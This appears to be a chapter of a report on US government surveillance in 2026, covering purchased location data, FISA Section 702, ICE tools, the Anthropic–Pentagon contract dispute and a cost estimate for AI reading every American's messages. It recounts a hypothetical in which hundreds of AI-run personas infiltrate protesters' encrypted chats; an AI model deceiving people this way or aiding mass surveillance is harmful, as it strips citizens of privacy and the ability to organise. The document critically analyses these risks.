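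*The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) explains that the ruling doesn't stop police from getting location histories. Nor does the ruling settle whether agencies may buy them. *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026), a discussion among three law professors, answers "Maybe". The argument for requiring a warrant is that the Court protected the information itself, and Marta did not agree to police surveillance when she checked the weather. The argument against is that the broker sells willingly and anyone with the money could buy the same data. The Court also repeated that location differs from bank records, so Marta's card payments have much less constitutional protection than her movements.

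Congress has not banned such purchases. The House passed a bill to do so in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The main dispute in 2026 has been over a different power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. Many legislators want to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching that collection for Americans' messages.

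On 11 June the House voted 198 to 218 against extending Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows warrantless surveillance; the extension needed a two-thirds majority (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The law lapsed the next day, but collection continued because a court had approved the programme in March for a year, until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The administration wants Congress to restore the power, but as of 18 November legislators had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). A coalition of 27 groups opposes attaching it, and one of the coalition's supporters also wants a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers (Demand Progress, *Privacy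 Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

### Systems that join the records

The best-documented buyer is ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In September 2025 it paid about $2 million for two Penlink products, Webloc and Tangles, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). Webloc shows which phones were in a place at a given time and where else they have been. Tangles monitors social media, and can try to identify a face in a picture and put accounts on a watch list. The Independent reported that, according to procurement records that Forbes obtained, Tangles also takes in location data, financial records and data extracted from phones.

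*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that ICE's contract with Penlink gives it access to data on hundreds of millions of people. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, nevertheless signed another contract with Penlink starting 1 April, worth $2.9 million at first and possibly $8.3 million in all, according to ScheerPost's *DHS Is Buying Access to Real-Time Location Data* (2026). The product covered by the new contract can intercept live calls and texts. Federal law requires a court order to listen to a call, so the purchase doesn't show that the department listens to calls without one.

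ICE also uses ELITE, an app from the software company Palantir. It maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026). The Border Patrol's system is closer to the alerts that police receive in Xinjiang. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency uses licence-plate cameras across the country and an algorithm that flags drivers whose routes look suspicious, and that local police then stop some of them.

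President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with each other. That summer, ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people, but the authority could match only about 47,000, or 3.7%. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025.

The agencies say these practices are legal and useful. *Inside ICE's Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* (Cox, 2026) reports that an internal ICE legal analysis concluded officers could search the commercial location data without a warrant. In March 2026, Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and had "led to some valuable intelligence for us". Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) argues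 that good results don't make a purchase lawful, and no court had tested the FBI's legal theory.

Outsiders can't check whether these data purchases are useful. In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data they buy, including some figures on how much they buy and spend. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that law enforcement agencies have published nothing comparable.

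### What commentators foresee

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), the journalist James Ball imagines a city preparing to protest against an ICE operation. In his scenario, federal agencies use purchased data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Hundreds of AI-run personas with months of ordinary posts gain invitations to the protesters' encrypted chat groups. By the time anyone reaches the street, cameras are ready to recognise the organisers. Ball says this is hypothetical, but argues that the technology already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent its use in this way.

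| Claim | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The FBI buys location data | The director's testimony to the Senate |
| ICE can look up phones' past locations without a warrant | Purchasing records and material that 404 Media obtained |
| ICE's software suggests whom to deport and where to find them | Press reports on the ELITE app |
| Agencies can forecast what a named person will do | ICE bought Tangles and Webloc partly for "predictive analytics", according to 404 Media, but has published no results |
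| Agencies use AI to read most Americans' messages | None |

Secrecy makes the last two rows uncertain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and mainly about Britain, concludes that intelligence agencies can likely use AI to map relationships and predict movements. The organisation pieced this together from leaks, cryptic purchasing notices and public statements, which are better evidence of agencies' interest in these abilities than of how well they work.

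### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a public dispute arose over what AI may do with lawfully acquired records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion.

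| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
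| August | A federal judge in California rules one of two designations unlawful |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by 2 votes to 1 |

The Pentagon said the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. It also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and contacts, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

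The two sides therefore disagreed about what "lawful" would rule out. If buying the records is legal and no statute forbids analysing them, a promise to stay within the law permits much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry that a supplier that decides which uses are acceptable might withdraw a function soldiers depend on. The appeals court accepted this, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judge in California had found instead that the Pentagon was punishing the company for criticising its views on AI.

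The rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The cases concerned the government's right to exclude a supplier and did not change the law on analysing purchased records.

Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. One company's refusal can make a use politically harder and lead a rival to offer stricter terms, but it can't prevent the use while other capable models are for sale.

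### The price of reading everyone's messages

Epstein, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, argues that automation has removed the limit that staff numbers used to set on government surveillance. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff for 16 million people, or one for every 176, as well as between 170,000 and 190,000 informants. At the same ratios, the United States would need 1.9 million staff and about 3.8 million informants.

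Language models split text into tokens, which are short pieces of words. Suppose each of 340 million Americans writes and receives 2,000 tokens of messages a day, about 1,500 words, and a small model processes them for $0.10 per million tokens.

340 million people × 2,000 tokens = 680 billion tokens a day

680,000 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $68,000 a day

A person reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes to read one American's messages from a single day. Reading everyone's would take 34 million hours a day, or 4.25 million people working eight-hour shifts every day. The cost of using an AI model instead depends on the assumptions, but it remains affordable across a wide range of them.

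| Assumption | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $68,000 | $25 million |
| The model also writes 100 tokens about each person, at $0.40 per million | $81,600 | $30 million |
| Ten times as much text per person | $680,000 | $248 million |
| A model that costs fifty times as much | $3.4 million | $1.2 billion |

Even the last figure is only about 1% of annual US intelligence spending, so Epstein is right if we consider only reading.

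The calculation leaves out several harder problems, the first of which is getting the messages. No agency receives every American's messages. Section 702 covers foreigners abroad and the people they write to, and the location data that brokers sell contains no conversations. To get the rest, the government would have to compel phone and internet companies to copy messages in bulk, which would need a new law or a very bold interpretation of an existing one.

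The second gap is encryption, which stops the companies that carry WhatsApp, Signal and iPhone-to-iPhone messages from reading them. An agency would have to get the text from the phone itself, by breaking into phones one at a time or forcing Apple and Google to help. Ball's AI personas would be an easier way into group chats, because a member can read everything in the group, but they would not work on a private chat between two sisters.

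A model that wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000 would still flag 34,000 innocent people every day. If an investigator spent an hour on each, the work would need 4,250 investigators, and if each case took a full day it would need 34,000, nearly as many people as the FBI employs. A better model could recheck the flagged cases first and dismiss many of them, but it would have only the same messages, and a joke or a line from a film might still look like a threat.

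Finally, people still have to act on the cases that remain. ELITE can suggest an address, but officers have to drive there, and lawyers and judges have to deal with the person they bring back. Labour therefore now limits how many people a government can act against, rather than how many it can watch. A government that wants to deal with a few thousand opponents no longer needs a secret police force like the Stasi to find them.

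### Whether analysis was ever the obstacle

Sceptics reply that a lack of analysis seldom limited governments. After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress results. According to Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Snowden's documents, it could cite one donation of $8,500 to a Somali militant group. The case can support either side, because Ball thinks the NSA had more data than it could analyse at the time.

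The school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 supports the sceptics more clearly. Six weeks earlier, a caller had told the FBI that the future gunman had guns and might attack a school. The FBI later admitted that nobody had passed the warning to its Miami office. Better analysis could not have given the FBI a more specific warning than the one it already had.

Rules also affect how much agencies search the data they hold. The FBI ran about 119,000 searches for Americans' information in the Section 702 collection in the year to November 2022. Two years later the annual figure was about 5,500, after the FBI and Congress had tightened the requirements for who must approve a search, though the data and computers were still available.

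Institutions can also change in the other direction, and AI may make that easier. The Stasi depended on tens of thousands of officers doing as they were told, and any of them could have refused, warned a target or leaked a file. Snowden, who did leak files, was one contractor among thousands. If AI did the same reading with a few dozen engineers, fewer people would have the chance to object. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, expects individual rights to last only "on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence". That is too bleak, because Chatrie and the House vote had nothing to do with incompetence. But the sceptics' argument offers little comfort if a government is trying to change the institutions it relies on.

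### Plenty of information, limited control

Judged by the six conditions, the United States is strongest on records. Coverage is broad but has gaps, since Webloc's data comes only from phones with certain apps, and people can switch off location sharing or delete their advertising identifier. Agencies can identify the owners of many phones, but ELITE's confidence scores and the tax authority's 3.7% match rate show that the government often does not know where a given person lives. The United States has gone further than Russia in joining commercial and official records, and it can buy companies' data without owning the companies.

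Records alone do not let the government control what people do. To block Marta's payments or apps, it would still need the methods used in the earlier cases, such as a sanctions listing or a demand to Apple, and those are slow, public and open to challenge in court when they affect many citizens. Marta can also easily limit what the records show by using encrypted messages or leaving her phone at home, although she can't avoid tax records or cameras that read number plates.

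The president can order federal agencies to share personal records, but this control is incomplete. Judges have blocked some of the sharing, Congress let Section 702 lapse, and Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

Foreigners in the United States have much less protection. The State Department has used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders and revoked visas under a programme known as "catch and revoke". People whose visas are revoked can lose their studies, job and home in the country at once. A software flag can lead to revocation within weeks, and the government can carry it out without an intermediary.
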